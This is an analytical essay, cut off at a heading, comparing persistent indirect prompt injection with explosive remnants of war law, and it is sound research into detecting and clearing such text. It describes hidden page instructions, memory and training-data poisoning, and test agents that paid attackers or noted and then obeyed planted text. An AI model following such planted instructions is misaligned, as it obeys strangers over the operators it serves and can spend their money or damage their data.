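# Who should clear persistent adversarial instructions aimed at future AI agents: what the law on explosive remnants of war offers and where it fails

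## The hazard and the treaties it is compared with

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that reads material and takes actions for someone, such as browsing, making payments or running code. An adversarial instruction is text that someone puts where an AI agent will read it, such as in a web page, shared document, email or product review, to make the agent do something its operator did not ask for. Security researchers call this kind of attack indirect prompt injection. A prompt is the input to a language model, and the attack is indirect because the attacker never interacts with the agent directly. The agent picks up the text during its ordinary work.

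Some of this text stays in place for a long time, and agents will go on reading it even though its author may have forgotten about it or sold the website. Governments have dealt with a similar physical problem for decades, because mines, booby-traps and unexploded shells remain dangerous after the soldiers who left them have gone home. Four treaties divide up the work of clearing them. These treaties bind states and cover munitions and physical devices, so applying them to text is an analogy, not a reading of the law.

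### How an agent comes to obey text it was only meant to read

A hypothetical firm buys its office supplies through an AI agent. An employee asks the agent to compare three suppliers and order the cheapest printer paper. One supplier's page contains an instruction, in white text on a white background, for AI systems to add a box of blue pens to every order. A person looking at the page sees a blank strip, but the agent's software extracts all the text and passes it to the language model. The agent may then order pens that nobody at the firm wanted.

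This happens because the model receives one long run of text: the developer's standing instructions, then the employee's request, then the contents of the three pages. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trace the weakness to applications that put instructions and third-party data into a single natural-language context and have no reliable way to preserve the boundary between them.

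Developers can try to separate instructions from data by labelling outside material as data, or by training the model to give priority to its operator. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that such measures impose a distinction that the underlying technology does not make. A language model predicts the next token (a word or fragment of a word) from all the text so far, and nothing in that operation separates instructions from data.

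Mixing commands with content is an old mistake that engineers have corrected before. In *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (Schneier on Security, 2024), the security writer Bruce Schneier describes how the telephone network once carried its control signals on the same channel as callers' voices, so a caller could whistle commands to the switch. A system that became standard in the 1980s sent the commands down a separate channel, and whistling stopped working. Databases can have the same flaw. In an SQL injection attack, named after the language that databases use, an attacker types a command into a field meant for a name or an address. Programmers can now write queries in a form that guarantees the database will never run such an entry as a command.

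David C thinks the database comparison is dangerous because the database problem was solved, whereas language models have no equivalent guarantee and may never have one. David C prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program with privileges that an outsider tricks it into using for the outsider's benefit. The purchasing agent fits this description because it can spend the firm's money and the supplier cannot, but a line on the supplier's page may be enough to direct the spending. Eric Lawrence, who works on Microsoft Defender, describes the same danger in text/plain's *AI Injection Attacks*, where the agent makes purchases from its user's wallet on the orders of whoever wrote the web page.

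Agents do not follow every instruction they meet. Khodayari and colleagues took 100 instructions found on real web pages and asked 13 models to summarise the pages in four different formats, for a total of 5,200 trials. When software had stripped the pages to plain text, the models followed the planted instructions 3.9% of the time, and the smallest models did so 8% of the time. When the models received the raw response from the web server, the rate was 0.2%. The researchers' explanation is that the code around a hidden line shows that it is hidden, and without that code the line reads as ordinary prose.

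The raw pages were often too long for the models, and about a quarter of those trials ended in an error, so the low rates partly reflect failures rather than resistance. In six cases a model pointed out the planted instruction and then followed it anyway. The task was also limited to summarising, with no tools and no money to spend, so the trials tested one component and not whole agents. Still, they show that whether a planted line works depends on the model and on how the software prepares the page, and the person who wrote the line controls neither. An old line that had no effect on last year's agents could therefore work on next year's, and one that worked could stop working.

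### What "persistent" means

An adversarial instruction is persistent if it can remain in place, without further effort from its author, until a later agent reads it. Such instructions can be stored in several kinds of places.

The simplest is the page where its author put it. Web text has no expiry date, so the line about pens will stay on the supplier's page until someone edits it. Copies are harder to deal with. The Internet Archive keeps old versions of web pages, and Common Crawl, a public archive of billions of pages, supplies researchers and companies that train AI models. If the supplier deletes the line, the copies do not change. Khodayari and colleagues saw this when they went back to the live pages a few months later and found that some of the instructions they had collected were gone.

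Text can also pass from such an archive into a training set, the material a developer uses to build a model. But a model in training is not carrying out a task, so the line does not cause it to order pens at that moment. Any effect would appear later, in the behaviour of the finished model.

The last place is the agent's own memory. Many assistants now keep notes from one session to the next, so that the person they work for need not repeat everything. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for attacks on such memory, reduces the process to two operations. When session $t$ ends, the system updates its store:

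$$M_t = U(M_{t-1}, \tau_t)$$

Here $M$ is the memory, $\tau_t$ is the record of the session, including whatever the agent read, and $U$ stands for any method of deciding what to keep. Before the next session the system looks up what seems relevant to the new task $x_{t+1}$:

$$c_{t+1} = \rho(M_t, x_{t+1})$$

The operation $\rho$ is the look-up, and $c_{t+1}$ is what it returns to the agent. If $\tau_t$ contains a planted line, some version of that line may enter $M_t$ and come back in a session unrelated to the original page.

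In the invented case, the agent might store a note that the firm likes blue pens and order them a month later from a different supplier, even if the first supplier had cleaned its page by then. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026), a study of six classes of these attacks, reports that agents retrieve stored entries without checking where they came from. Its attacks succeeded about half the time on average across two agents, and existing defences against prompt injection failed to deal with them.

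Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, found that planted text could lie dormant in an assistant's memory and steer later conversations. Models differed greatly in how often they stored it. GPT-5.5 stored the false memory in up to 99.8% of trials, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in only 15 of 200 cases aimed at an agent's actions.

### Explosive remnants of war and the four treaties

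The United Nations' *Protocol on Explosive Remnants of War*, usually called Protocol V, defines its subject more narrowly than the name suggests, covering only unexploded and abandoned ordnance. Unexploded ordnance is a munition that someone prepared and used in an armed conflict and that should have exploded but did not. Abandoned ordnance is a munition that a party to the conflict never used, left behind or dumped, and no longer controls. The definition leaves out mines and booby-traps, which an earlier treaty already covered. The split has some logic, since a mine in a field, unlike a dud shell, is still working as its maker intended.

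The distinction between landmines and unexploded ordnance matters little to people who live near them, and the casualty figures combine the two. Together they killed or injured 6,929 people in 2025, about 84% of them civilians, according to the International Campaign to Ban Landmines' annual Landmine Monitor, as reported in ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). In Syria the number rose by more than half, to 1,602, in the year after the Assad government fell, when much of the fighting was over and people were going home. *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026), from the clearance charity Mines Advisory Group, reports that at least 65 states and other areas have known or suspected anti-personnel mines, and that the amount of land cleared or released as safe fell in 2025.

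Two of the four treaties are protocols to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a framework agreement with separate rules for different weapons. The United Nations' *Amended Protocol II* (1996) restricts mines, booby-traps and similar devices but does not ban them all. States negotiated Protocol V in 2002 and 2003 and adopted it on 28 November 2003, according to the UN's disarmament office, UNODA. It took effect in November 2006.

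The other two treaties stand alone, and each bans a weapon outright. The Mine Ban Convention of 1997, formally the United Nations' *Convention on the Prohibition of the Use, Stockpiling, Production and Transfer*, covers anti-personnel mines. The United Nations' *Convention on Cluster Munitions* (2008), in force since August 2010, covers weapons that scatter many small explosives, some of which tend to fail to explode and lie where they land. The convention's *Lausanne Action Plan* notes that the weapons' effects can last for decades.

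| Treaty | Year adopted | Items covered | Who must clear | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amended Protocol II | 1996 | Mines, booby-traps and other hand-placed devices | The party in control of the area | None fixed: "without delay" after active hostilities end |
| Mine Ban Convention | 1997 | Anti-personnel mines only | The state with jurisdiction or control over the area | Ten years after the treaty takes effect for that state; renewable extensions of up to ten years |
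| Protocol V | 2003 | Unexploded and abandoned ordnance, excluding mines and booby-traps | The party in control of the territory | None fixed: "as soon as feasible" after active hostilities end |
| Convention on Cluster Munitions | 2008 | Cluster munitions and bomblets that failed or that someone abandoned | The state with jurisdiction or control over the area | Ten years after the treaty takes effect for that state, or after hostilities end if the remnants are newer; renewable extensions of up to five years |

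The fourth column is nearly the same throughout. In every case, whoever controls the ground is responsible for clearing it, even if someone else contaminated it. The party that used the weapons also has duties, which are stronger in some treaties than in others.

The last column is much less uniform. Amended Protocol II covers mines built to destroy vehicles, but the Mine Ban Convention does not, so a state that belongs to both may have ten years to deal with one mine and no fixed date for another in the same field. Protocol V's clearance duty does not cover remnants that were already on a state's territory when the protocol took effect there, though the state has a right to seek help with them. The treaties also do not bind every state. The Mine Ban Convention has 162 parties, and five European states have recently left it.

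### Who might owe what

For text, the question is who should detect, mark, report and remove an adversarial instruction when its author is absent, unknown or unwilling to help. By analogy with the treaties, three parties could hold these duties.

The planter is whoever placed the instruction. The treaties call the corresponding party the "user" of a weapon, which is confusing here because AI systems also have users. Planters need not be criminals. Khodayari and colleagues found many site owners who had planted instructions to stop AI systems from harvesting personal information or copyrighted work. Whatever the motive, such text counts as adversarial because it is meant to override what the agent's operator asked for.

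The party in control is whoever can change or delete the place where the instruction sits. This is often the planter, as it would be if the supplier had written the line about pens to sell more pens, but it is often someone else. Lawrence, in text/plain, observes that even well-known and reputable sites carry comments, advertisements and snippets from strangers. The site's owner controls the page but may not know what is on it.

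The later occupant is whoever gains control of the place after the instruction is there. Suppose a marketing contractor wrote the line about pens and then went out of business, and a competitor bought the supplier along with its website. The contractor is the planter, the supplier was the party in control, and the competitor is a later occupant, which neither made the hazard nor knew about it. An archive that holds a copy of the page is the party in control of that copy. The firm whose agent went shopping controls none of these places, but it may well control the agent's memory, and if the note about blue pens is stored there, the firm has to clear it.

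Detecting an instruction means finding the text and establishing that it works as an instruction to agents, since a tutorial on prompt injection may contain the same words harmlessly. Marking it means attaching a warning that agents or their operators can act on before anyone has removed the text. Reporting it means describing it and its location to the people who run the affected place, hold copies of it or send agents there. Removing it means deleting or altering the text so that no later agent takes it in. These tasks can be split between parties, as they are under Protocol V, where the side that fired the shells is supposed to hand over its records and the side that holds the ground has to clear it.

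## How much there is, who put it there and how long it lasts

Khodayari and colleagues made the most detailed count of adversarial instructions on the public web, using Common Crawl's October 2025 collection. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million hosts, about half of the collection, for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection. A host is the named machine behind an address, so the number of hosts is roughly the number of websites. They added about 3,300 matches from Censys and Shodan, two search engines that find servers by scanning the internet rather than by following links.

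A phrase search also catches tutorials, code samples and news stories about prompt injection. Two reviewers therefore checked the 31,206 matches, often in groups with the same wording and position on the page, and discarded about half. That left 15,387 instructions on 11,722 pages.

These instructions are rare. In the Common Crawl data, about one page in 124,000 and one host in 87,000 contained one. The true number is higher, because the search could find only explicit text in familiar English phrasing. It missed disguised wording, instructions inside images, pages behind a login and sites that show AI agents a different version from the one ordinary crawlers see. The instructions were less common on the 10,000 most popular sites than on those ranked between 100,000 and one million, so an agent that keeps to well-known sites should meet fewer of them.

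About half of the 15,387 were in HTTP headers, the lines of technical information that a server sends before a page and that browsers do not display. The reviewers accepted every header match as genuine because they saw no ordinary reason for such phrases to be there. In a newer scan for the security firm Signals Corps, described in *Prompt injection in HTTP headers*, Andrews (2026) searched 217 million web responses and found 7,959 sites whose headers addressed AI agents, but only 30 injection attempts among them.

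The gap is smaller than it looks, because the larger totals come from the two scanning engines and from sites that send the same header with every page. In the Common Crawl data, the header instructions came from at most 179 hosts, in a search more than five times the size of Andrews's. The measured amount of adversarial text depends heavily on whether one counts instructions, pages or sites.

### Who planted the instructions, and why

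Khodayari and colleagues worked out by hand who had placed each of the 12,075 instructions in the Common Crawl data.

| Who placed the text | Instructions | Share | Pages | Hosts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The site's operator | 9,731 | 80.6% | 7,491 | 179 |
| Outside contributors, such as employers posting jobs | 2,124 | 17.6% | 2,058 | 25 |
| Users writing comments or posts | 220 | 1.8% | 127 | 81 |

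For four in five instructions, the planter is also the party in control, so nobody needs a treaty to work out who should delete the text. Outside planters account for a larger share of sites than of instructions. On 106 of the 285 hosts (37%), the text came from someone other than the operator. Few of these sites are job boards or marketplaces, but a single one may have hundreds of separate planters. Only 220 instructions are in comments, spread across 81 sites whose operators probably don't know they are there.

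The operators' share of the whole problem is probably lower than 80.6%, because Common Crawl skips most social media and all email and private documents, where agents mostly read text by strangers. Some operators may not have added the instructions deliberately. One wording appeared on 1,018 separate hosts in the full data, which looks more like a default setting in shared software than a thousand separate decisions. If it is a default, the software supplier is the planter, and the site owners are in much the same position as the job boards.

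The researchers sorted all 15,387 instructions by aim and often gave an instruction more than one label. On the offensive side, 8,894 were meant to disrupt the AI system, nearly all by making it produce nonsense. Another 1,521 promoted a product, a source or a job candidate, and only 13 were attempts to extract secrets. On the defensive side, 4,093 were meant to protect personal information or copyrighted work, and 3,096 were meant to expose bots, for instance by getting an AI system to reveal itself in a sign-up form. The researchers could not determine the purpose of a further 2,632.

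The offensive and defensive groups overlap a great deal. Of the 2,042 hosts, 1,840 had the nonsense-producing instructions and 1,795 had the data-protection ones, so at least 1,593 had both. Most likely, many site owners protect their data by spoiling the output of whatever collects it. Whether a defensive purpose excuses whoever planted the instructions is a legal question, but someone whose agent visits the page for an innocent reason can still get gibberish back.

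Security companies have searched specifically for malicious instructions and found more of them, though they give few absolute numbers. *AI threats in the wild* (2026) describes Google's scan of several monthly Common Crawl snapshots, each containing two to three billion pages. The researchers filtered pages by phrase, used Gemini to classify the intent of the suspicious text, and reviewed the results by hand. Much of what they found was pranks, harmless guidance for AI summaries, self-promotion and attempts to keep agents away. They also found a small number of attempts to steal data, and some commands to delete the files on a user's machine, though they thought these commands were unlikely to succeed.

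Between November 2025 and February 2026, the malicious category grew by 32%. At that rate it would triple in a year, but two measurements three months apart are weak evidence of a trend. Google published no counts, so the growth could have started from ten cases or ten thousand.

*Fooling AI Agents* (2026) uses monitoring data from Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks. Irrelevant output was again the most common aim, at 28.6%, but 14.2% of the cases were attempts to destroy data. In the academic study, only 157 of the 15,387 instructions, about 1%, were attempts to inject commands of any kind. The two samples are not comparable, because a security company's monitoring is designed to find dangerous sites. Among Unit 42's cases, one site tried to make agents buy running shoes, another tried to make them send $5,000 to its owner, and a scam advertisement contained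 24 separate attempts to get past an AI system that reviews advertisements.

Nobody has yet found evidence of a large coordinated effort. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, neither Google nor the security firm Forcepoint saw sophisticated campaigns, although Forcepoint took the use of the same templates on several domains as a sign of organised tooling. Khodayari and colleagues found that 54 basic wordings account for 95% of the instructions in their data. Some of this repetition may come from criminals sharing tools, and some presumably comes from site owners copying a trick from one another.

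### How often the instructions work

Across all four page formats in the summarising trials described earlier, small models followed the planted text in 4.2% of trials (50 of 1,200), large open models in 1.2% and medium-sized ones in 0.6%. The closed models, whose developers do not disclose their size, also followed it in 0.6% (5 of 800). They flagged the instruction most often, in a quarter of their trials, compared with about one in twenty for the small models.

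These are low rates, and most of the text in the sample was crude. Instructions written for a particular kind of agent can succeed more often. Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* reports on a fake software documentation page that directed coding agents to pay $3 in cryptocurrency for a worthless licence key. The security firm Zscaler ran its own agent on the page with 26 models, and four made the payment. In a second test, on a site that impersonated a cryptocurrency service, two models rated the fake as legitimate when they had no trusted reference for the real service, but none did when they could compare it with the genuine site.

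Both sets of results come from researchers' own test systems. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case in which hidden text had fooled an advertisement checker in actual use. The evidence therefore mostly shows what harm could happen, whereas casualty lists confirm the harm from landmines. Unlike a mine, though, an instruction remains dangerous after it takes effect, because the text stays on the page. If the 0.6% rate for a closed model held for agents in actual use, a page read ten thousand times would misdirect agents about sixty times.

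### How long an instruction lasts

The comparison with explosive remnants of war is only interesting if the instructions persist. To test this, Khodayari and colleagues took each Common Crawl page that had an instruction in October 2025, looked for Internet Archive copies from about three, six and twelve months earlier, and ran the same search on them. Among the pages with an archived copy, 93.1% already had an instruction three months before, 77.3% six months before and 65.8% twelve months before. They concluded that prompt injection is highly durable.

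That conclusion is stronger than the look-back can support. The sample consists only of pages that still had an instruction in October 2025, so it misses anything planted in 2024 and deleted the following spring. The 65.8% is therefore the share of surviving cases that were at least a year old, and it does not measure the share of all instructions that survive a year. It is also slightly too high, because it leaves out pages with no archived copy. If none of those pages had an instruction a year earlier, the figure falls to 59%.

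The same paper also contains an incidental forward measurement. In January 2026 the researchers returned to the live pages to check whether human readers could see the planted text. They checked only the 4,608 instructions in ordinary page elements, such as paragraphs and boxes, leaving out headers, code comments and other material that browsers never display. They could no longer find 1,583 of the 4,608. Some sites might have been hiding the text from an automated browser, so the researchers reloaded pages in a normal one and checked by hand.

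The gap between October and January is about three months, so the share that survived three months is

$$S_{3\,\text{months}} = 1 - \frac{1583}{4608} \approx 0.656$$

If instructions kept disappearing at that rate, the survivors after one year and after ten years would be

$$S_{1\,\text{year}} = 0.656^{4} \approx 0.19 \qquad S_{10\,\text{years}} = 0.656^{40} \approx 0.00000005$$

So about 19% would last a year. In round numbers, the 4,608 instructions would shrink to about 860 after one year and to a single one after five, and the chance of any of them lasting a decade would be negligible. (The calculation treats 86 instructions on pages that would not load as survivors. If they were gone as well, the one-year figure is 17%.)

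But the backward measurement shows that the constant rate cannot be right for the web as a whole. If people planted instructions at a steady pace and all instructions disappeared at the rate just calculated, only 19% of those in place on any given day would be more than a year old. In the archived copies, the figure is around 60%. If planting is speeding up, as Google's scan suggests, the mismatch is worse, because the expected share would be even less than 19%.

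A mixture of short-lived and durable text explains most of this. An instruction in a job advertisement disappears with the advertisement when the employer fills the job. Text in a site template appears on every page until someone redesigns the site. A header set in the server's configuration can last even longer, because people looking at the site never see it. The researchers' examples of vanished text are expired listings, changed forms and deleted content. Their data also include an example of durable text, a single wording that appeared on 540 pages of one host.

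The two measurements also draw on this mixture in different proportions. The backward one covers every kind of placement, including headers, and more of that text is durable. The forward one covers only page elements, where the listings are. Without this difference, the mixture would not explain why 93% of the pages in the backward sample already had an instruction three months earlier, while 34% of the instructions in the forward sample were gone three months later.

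The one-year survival rate for text in page elements is somewhere between 19% and 66%, assuming the text is a mixture of groups that each disappear at their own steady rate. It would be 66% if the 34% that disappeared over the three months was all in listings and everything else was in templates that nobody ever edits. One follow-up visit cannot narrow the range, but a second visit to the same pages in October 2026 would have been very informative.

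The 1,583 disappearances also amount to fewer than 1,583 independent observations, because they occurred on only 95 hosts and one owner's redesign can remove hundreds of instructions at once. The instructions that persist are just as clustered. If a hundred pages have the same planted line in their footer, how long all hundred copies last may depend on one person.

### Whether anything could last for decades

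None of this evidence covers decades, and none could yet, because there was little reason to write instructions for a language model into a web page before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. The best substitute is data on how long web pages last. This gives a rough upper limit, since text on a live page cannot outlast the page, though the owner may delete it much sooner.

Estimates of page lifetimes vary widely. The Pew Research Center, in *When Online Content Disappears*, sampled pages from Common Crawl for each year since 2013, tried to open them in October 2023, and found that 62% of the 2013 pages were still reachable. Old Dominion University's Web Science and Digital Libraries group, in *Some URLs Are Immortal, Most Are Ephemeral* (2024), used 27.3 million addresses that the Internet Archive had first saved between 1996 and 2021, and found that 35% still worked in 2023. The samples differ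 in source and age, which probably explains much of the disagreement.

The Old Dominion researchers also estimated a half-life of nine years for sites' front pages and one year for deeper pages. They used only addresses that had died, so the true lifetimes are longer, but the planted instructions show the same contrast. *The Dawn of Today's Popular Domains* (2017), a study of 18 years of the archived German web, found it as well. Most addresses lasted less than a year, and shopping sites lost 73% of their addresses in the first year, while a small group of old pages persisted.

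An instruction in the template of a long-lived site could therefore plausibly last ten years or more, while one in a product listing almost certainly will not. Adversarial text on the live web is a milder problem than buried munitions because a shell stays in a field even if nobody maintains it, whereas a web page stays up only while someone pays for the server and the domain name, and people often stop paying. In the Old Dominion sample, 36% of the domains no longer existed by 2023. That ends the hazard at the original address unless someone later buys the name and restores the old content.

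### Copies that outlive the page

Copies of a page can survive after the page itself disappears. In the Internet Archive's *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2026), Sawood Alam checked Pew's full set of 5.4 million addresses against the Wayback Machine, the Archive's collection of saved pages. About 26% of the addresses were dead, but the Wayback Machine had copies for 16% of the full set, so only about one address in ten was dead with no copy there. Among general web pages from 2013, 38% were dead, and the Wayback Machine had copies of fewer than half of those (about 15% of all the 2013 pages).

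Alam notes that the Archive has also loaded recent Common Crawl data into the Wayback Machine, so a single visit by Common Crawl's software can leave the same text in two collections under different management. To remove the instruction, each collection would have to deal with its own copy. An agent researching a company's history, or following a dead link to its archived version, could read text that the company deleted years ago.

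Archived copies survive fairly well, at least over short periods. In *Where Did the Web Archive Go?*, Aturban, Nelson and Weigle (2021) tracked 16,627 saved pages in 17 archives for 14 months. Four of the archives changed their web addresses with no automatic way to find the new ones. Of the 1,981 saved pages in those four, 517 reappeared with some detail altered, such as the recorded time of capture, and 20 could not be found.

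More worryingly, an apparent spam site had taken over one of the old addresses by August 2018, after the European Archive changed its name and left the domain. Anyone who followed an old link to a preserved page would have reached whatever the new owner chose to put there. An archive's domain can change hands this way, and links from years of scholarship and journalism will go on sending readers to it.

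Developers also train models on crawl collections. Thompson (2024), in *Improved methodology for longitudinal Web analytics using Common Crawl*, puts Common Crawl at more than 100 billion pages. The archive supplies 97% of the documents in Dolma 3, a large open training collection. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimate that text planted in the comment section could reach a finished training set from only about 0.13% of crawled pages.

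Some developers also have a model rewrite the collected text before training. Graf and colleagues tested this kind of rewriting and found that it removed crude repeated instructions but preserved about two-thirds of false claims written in natural prose. The text that best survives rewriting is therefore a false statement rather than an instruction to an agent. A future model may have learned that statement as fact, and nobody can delete it from the model the way they would delete a line from a page.

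Agent memory is the more direct route, because text stored there can still work as an instruction. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Plant, Persist, Trigger*, found the same danger in an agent's session history and in its store of reusable skills. Even a job advertisement online for a single day can leave an instruction in one of these places, where it will remain until somebody finds and clears it.

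## Duties of those who planted the instructions

The treaties have separate rules for weapons that failed and for traps that are still set. The rules on traps impose heavier duties on whoever laid them, so the duties of someone who plants an instruction depend on which of the two the instruction resembles.

### Failed weapons and deliberate traps

The United Nations' Protocol V covers duds and abandoned munitions, while Amended Protocol II, formally the *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Mines, Booby-Traps* (1996), covers devices set to be triggered by a victim. In *A new protocol on explosive remnants of war*, Maresca, a lawyer at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), recalls that states deliberately treated anti-vehicle mines separately. Many states reasoned that such a mine is meant to stay armed until something triggers it, so if it hurts civilians,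 someone used it improperly, whereas a dud shell hurts civilians because it did not work.

Preventing duds mostly means making better shells. Protocol V's annex recommends quality control and live-fire testing, since a shell that explodes on impact leaves much less to clear. This advice doesn't help with adversarial text, which stays on the page even after it works. Preventing harm from traps means regulating where people may put them, how long they stay active and who gets a warning. These questions also make sense for a web page.

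Most adversarial instructions are traps in this sense. The line about blue pens on the hypothetical supplier's page has not failed if no agent visits this week. Amended Protocol II defines a booby-trap as something that "functions unexpectedly" when a person disturbs a harmless-looking object or performs "an apparently safe act", and reading a price list seems safe. The instructions are usually hidden too. Khodayari and colleagues found that about 87% of the instructions in their data were invisible to human visitors. Even in ordinary page elements, where text normally shows, only 236 of the 2,939 instructions they could check were visible.

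A smaller group of instructions more closely resembles the abandoned and unexploded ordnance that Protocol V covers. A folder of sample attack texts, left in a public archive after a research project closed, resembles a crate of abandoned shells, because nobody aimed it at anyone. A line in a CV that was meant for one employer's screening software is closer to a dud. If it didn't work, it may still be in the recruitment database when the employer changes software. Khodayari and colleagues found 48 instructions that promoted job candidates, so this category is real but small.

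Forgotten demonstrations are harder to classify. Suppose a speaker sets up a live page to show an audience how text can mislead an agent, and never takes it down. The speaker has abandoned the page, but its text can still mislead agents. Protocol V excludes mines even when an army abandons them. By the same logic, the page counts as a trap, and the speaker has the same duties as anyone who lays one.

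### Whether a booby-trap can consist of code

Samuel White's essay *Tripwires to Trojans* (Articles of War, 2025) comes closest to a legal argument for this comparison, though it discusses malicious code rather than text for AI agents. Schmitt's *Tallinn Manual on the International Law Applicable to Cyber Warfare* (2013), written by an international group of experts, had already included a rule on cyber booby traps.

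White splits the treaty definition of a booby-trap into four parts: (a) a device or material (b) designed or adapted to kill or injure, (c) which functions unexpectedly (d) when a person handles a harmless-looking object or does something apparently safe. On the first part, White argues that the law's purpose is to prevent harm, so the term need not be limited to physical hardware, and that lawyers already accept destructive cyber operations as "attacks". On the second, White would count foreseeable indirect effects, so writing code to cut the power to life-support machines could show an intention to kill. The last two parts are easy to meet, because people regard opening attachments and installing updates as safe, everyday acts. White also cites the negotiating record, in which delegates defined a booby-trap by its effects and discussed remote activation and delayed functions.

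Planted text fits three of these parts reasonably well. The "person" can be the employee who sends an agent to buy paper, since the employee performs the safe-looking act even if software does the reading. Calling a sentence a "device or material" is a stretch, but not much more of one than calling code a device. The argument fails on the requirement to kill or injure. None of the purposes that Khodayari and colleagues identified is physical injury, and the line about pens costs a firm only the price of a box of pens. Even the page written to make agents send its owner $5,000 was only attempted theft. An instruction might qualify if someone wrote it to make a hospital's agent give a fatal dose, but the web surveys found no such instruction.

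White accepts the limit and calls the subject a niche area because of it. But White's proposed definition of a cyber booby-trap is much wider. It would cover any digital mechanism with the "potential" to harm "persons, property, or essential systems", which would probably include the $5,000 page. White presents this as an interpretation that needs no new treaty. But the definition drops the requirement that someone designed the mechanism to injure, and it adds property to the list of harms. That looks like an amendment, which states would have to agree to.

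White's essay leaves out the one category in Amended Protocol II that includes damage. "Other devices" are hand-placed munitions and devices "designed to kill, injure or damage". They are set off by hand, by remote control or after a lapse of time, so they are a poor match for instructions that the victim triggers. The category that covers victim-triggered devices requires injury. An instruction written to sit in an agent's memory until a certain date might just fit "other devices", if text can be a device at all.

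More fundamentally, the protocol applies only to armed conflict and expressly excludes riots and sporadic violence. Almost all the instructions in the surveys come from people and businesses outside any armed conflict, so the treaty can serve only as a model of sensible duties for them.

The rule on booby-traps in Amended Protocol II would make a good model. It bans booby-traps attached to or associated with medical supplies, food, children's toys and several other things, whatever the military advantage. *Booby-traps (Rule 80)* (Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck, 2012) states the customary rule more broadly, extending it to objects "likely to attract civilians". The counterpart for text would be a short list of places where nobody may plant instructions, whatever the reason. It could include medical advice, emergency information and the documentation that coding agents rely on. Nobody has adopted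 such a list, but planters could already follow one.

### What the planter owes, before and after losing control

Article 3(2) of Amended Protocol II makes each party responsible for all the mines and traps it has used. The party must either get rid of them or keep them under the protocol's safeguards, even if they have hurt nobody.

A party that still controls the ground must do the clearance itself. Once it has lost control, Article 10(3) requires it to give the new party in control the technical and material assistance needed for clearance, "to the extent permitted by such party". Permission matters for text too, so a contractor who regrets planting an instruction on a former client's website should write to the client rather than log in with an old password and delete it.

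Protocol V contains a similar but weaker duty. A party that used munitions on territory it does not control "shall" provide help "where feasible", which may be technical, financial, material or in personnel. Article 4(4) of the United Nations' Convention on Cluster Munitions reaches further back in time, covering cluster munitions that a state used in another country before the treaty took effect for that state, but the state is only "strongly encouraged" to assist.

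The strictest precedent comes from chemical weapons law. Human Rights Watch's *User State Responsibility for Cluster Munition Clearance* (2008) points out that the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 requires a state to destroy all the chemical weapons it abandoned on another state's territory and to provide all the necessary money, experts and facilities.

| Treaty | What the party that left the weapon owes when someone else controls the ground |
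|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Destruction of the weapons, with all necessary resources |
| Amended Protocol II | The technical and material help that clearance needs, if the party in control permits it |
| Protocol V | Technical, financial, material or human help, "where feasible" |
| Convention on Cluster Munitions, for use before the treaty applied | Strong encouragement to give the same kinds of help |

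A planter who can edit the page should simply delete the instruction. One who cannot, such as someone whose job-board account has closed, can still tell the site where the text is, what it was meant to do, and which variants to search for. Handing over records is part of the same duty. A planter would rarely need to contribute money to clear a single comment, but a software supplier might if its default setting put the same instruction on a thousand sites.

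### How "the user clears" became "where feasible"

In 2000 the ICRC proposed a new protocol whose central principle was that the users of weapons should clear what they left, or provide the assistance needed to ensure that someone did. Human Rights Watch recounts that Finland's representative had already said during the 1995 talks on mines that those who laid mines must bear "the primary responsibility for clearing them", and that the Czech Republic and Peru took similar positions.

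Sanders, who chaired the Protocol V negotiations as a Dutch ambassador, describes the dispute over user responsibility in *Contending With Explosive Remnants of War*. The ICRC, campaign groups and many affected countries compared user responsibility to the environmental principle that the polluter pays. The states that expected to be users replied that they could not be held responsible for clearing territory they did not control. Their position prevailed, and Protocol V assigned clearance to whoever controls the territory. Many people thought the users' remaining duty to assist "where feasible" was too weak.

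The same outcome was also an improvement, as Maresca describes it. An earlier draft only required users "to cooperate" in clearing areas outside their control. The ICRC objected that this was less than Amended Protocol II already required for mines, and that former enemies would accuse each other of not cooperating and do nothing. Other delegations thought the affected state had to keep primary responsibility and that it was unrealistic to expect more than cooperation. The compromise came from a late proposal by the United States.

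States also disagreed over whether the protocol should cover munitions already on the ground. Austria, Brazil, China and Pakistan wanted it to, while Italy, France and Japan opposed extending its rules to old conflicts. The final protocol includes a right to seek help with old remnants but places no special duty on whoever left them.

States had the same argument again when they negotiated the treaty on cluster munitions. A draft they discussed in February 2008 said that past users "shall" assist. Human Rights Watch defended the word, arguing that old duds cause harm in the present, that users could have foreseen that harm, and that users know best what they dropped and where. It also cited American pollution law, under which companies have had to pay for dumping that may have been technically legal at the time. The final text of May 2008 replaced "shall" with "strongly encouraged".

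The best argument against making the users of munitions clear them is that an army cannot easily send engineers into territory its enemy now holds, and shouldn't be trusted to do so uninvited. That argument is much weaker for text. Site operators placed four in five of the instructions in the Common Crawl data, so they never lost control of the text. Most outside planters could still delete a comment or email a request for removal. If the duty to clear depends on feasibility, very few planters have an excuse.

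Foreseeability is also easier to establish for planted instructions than for unexploded shells. Someone who hides an instruction for AI agents intends a later agent to find it, whereas a gunner intends a shell to explode when it lands and does not want a dud. The planter may not have thought as far ahead as 2035, but can hardly be surprised if the text still works as written then.

The principle that those who used explosive weapons are responsible for the remnants does not carry over so well, because it assumes that someone knows who they were. When instructions are planted in an anonymous comment, it may be impossible to find out who wrote them.

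### Devices that switch themselves off

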